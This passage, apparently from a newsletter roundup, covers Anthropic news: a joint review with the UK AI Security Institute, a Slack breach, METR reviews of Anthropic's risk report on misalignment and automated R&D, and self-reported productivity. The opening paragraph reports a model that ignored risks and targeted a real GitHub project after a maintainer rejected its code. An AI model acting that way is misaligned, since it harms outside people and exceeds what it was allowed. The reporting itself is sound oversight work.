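Most of what has come out since the start of October is about the models. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, by Kumari, describes a joint review by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute of how the model behaved in the test where an open-source maintainer refused its code.

In late October, thezvi's *AI #192* reported that friendly hackers had got into Anthropic's Slack, the chat service its staff use, by exploiting flaws in other companies' products. The account is second-hand, but if it is right, it shows another weakness in something Anthropic depends on but didn't build. The main risk would be to research ideas, which engineers presumably discuss there all day.

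METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI, has reviewed two parts of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's report alone and describe it as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't remove anything. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. The company could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so.

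The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The figure, which also appears in METR's work on automated research, comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But even if the true figure were three, each engineer who returned from the security drive would be responsible for three times as much work, with no more time to consider how someone might abuse it. This is relevant to any plan to train engineers only once.

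The Indian Express notes that this report is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. For the investigation, Anthropic agreed to give METR access to a wide range of records and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by the start of December 2026. Its investigators can ask employees whose job it was to check the partner's network, and whether anyone had wondered if it was sealed.
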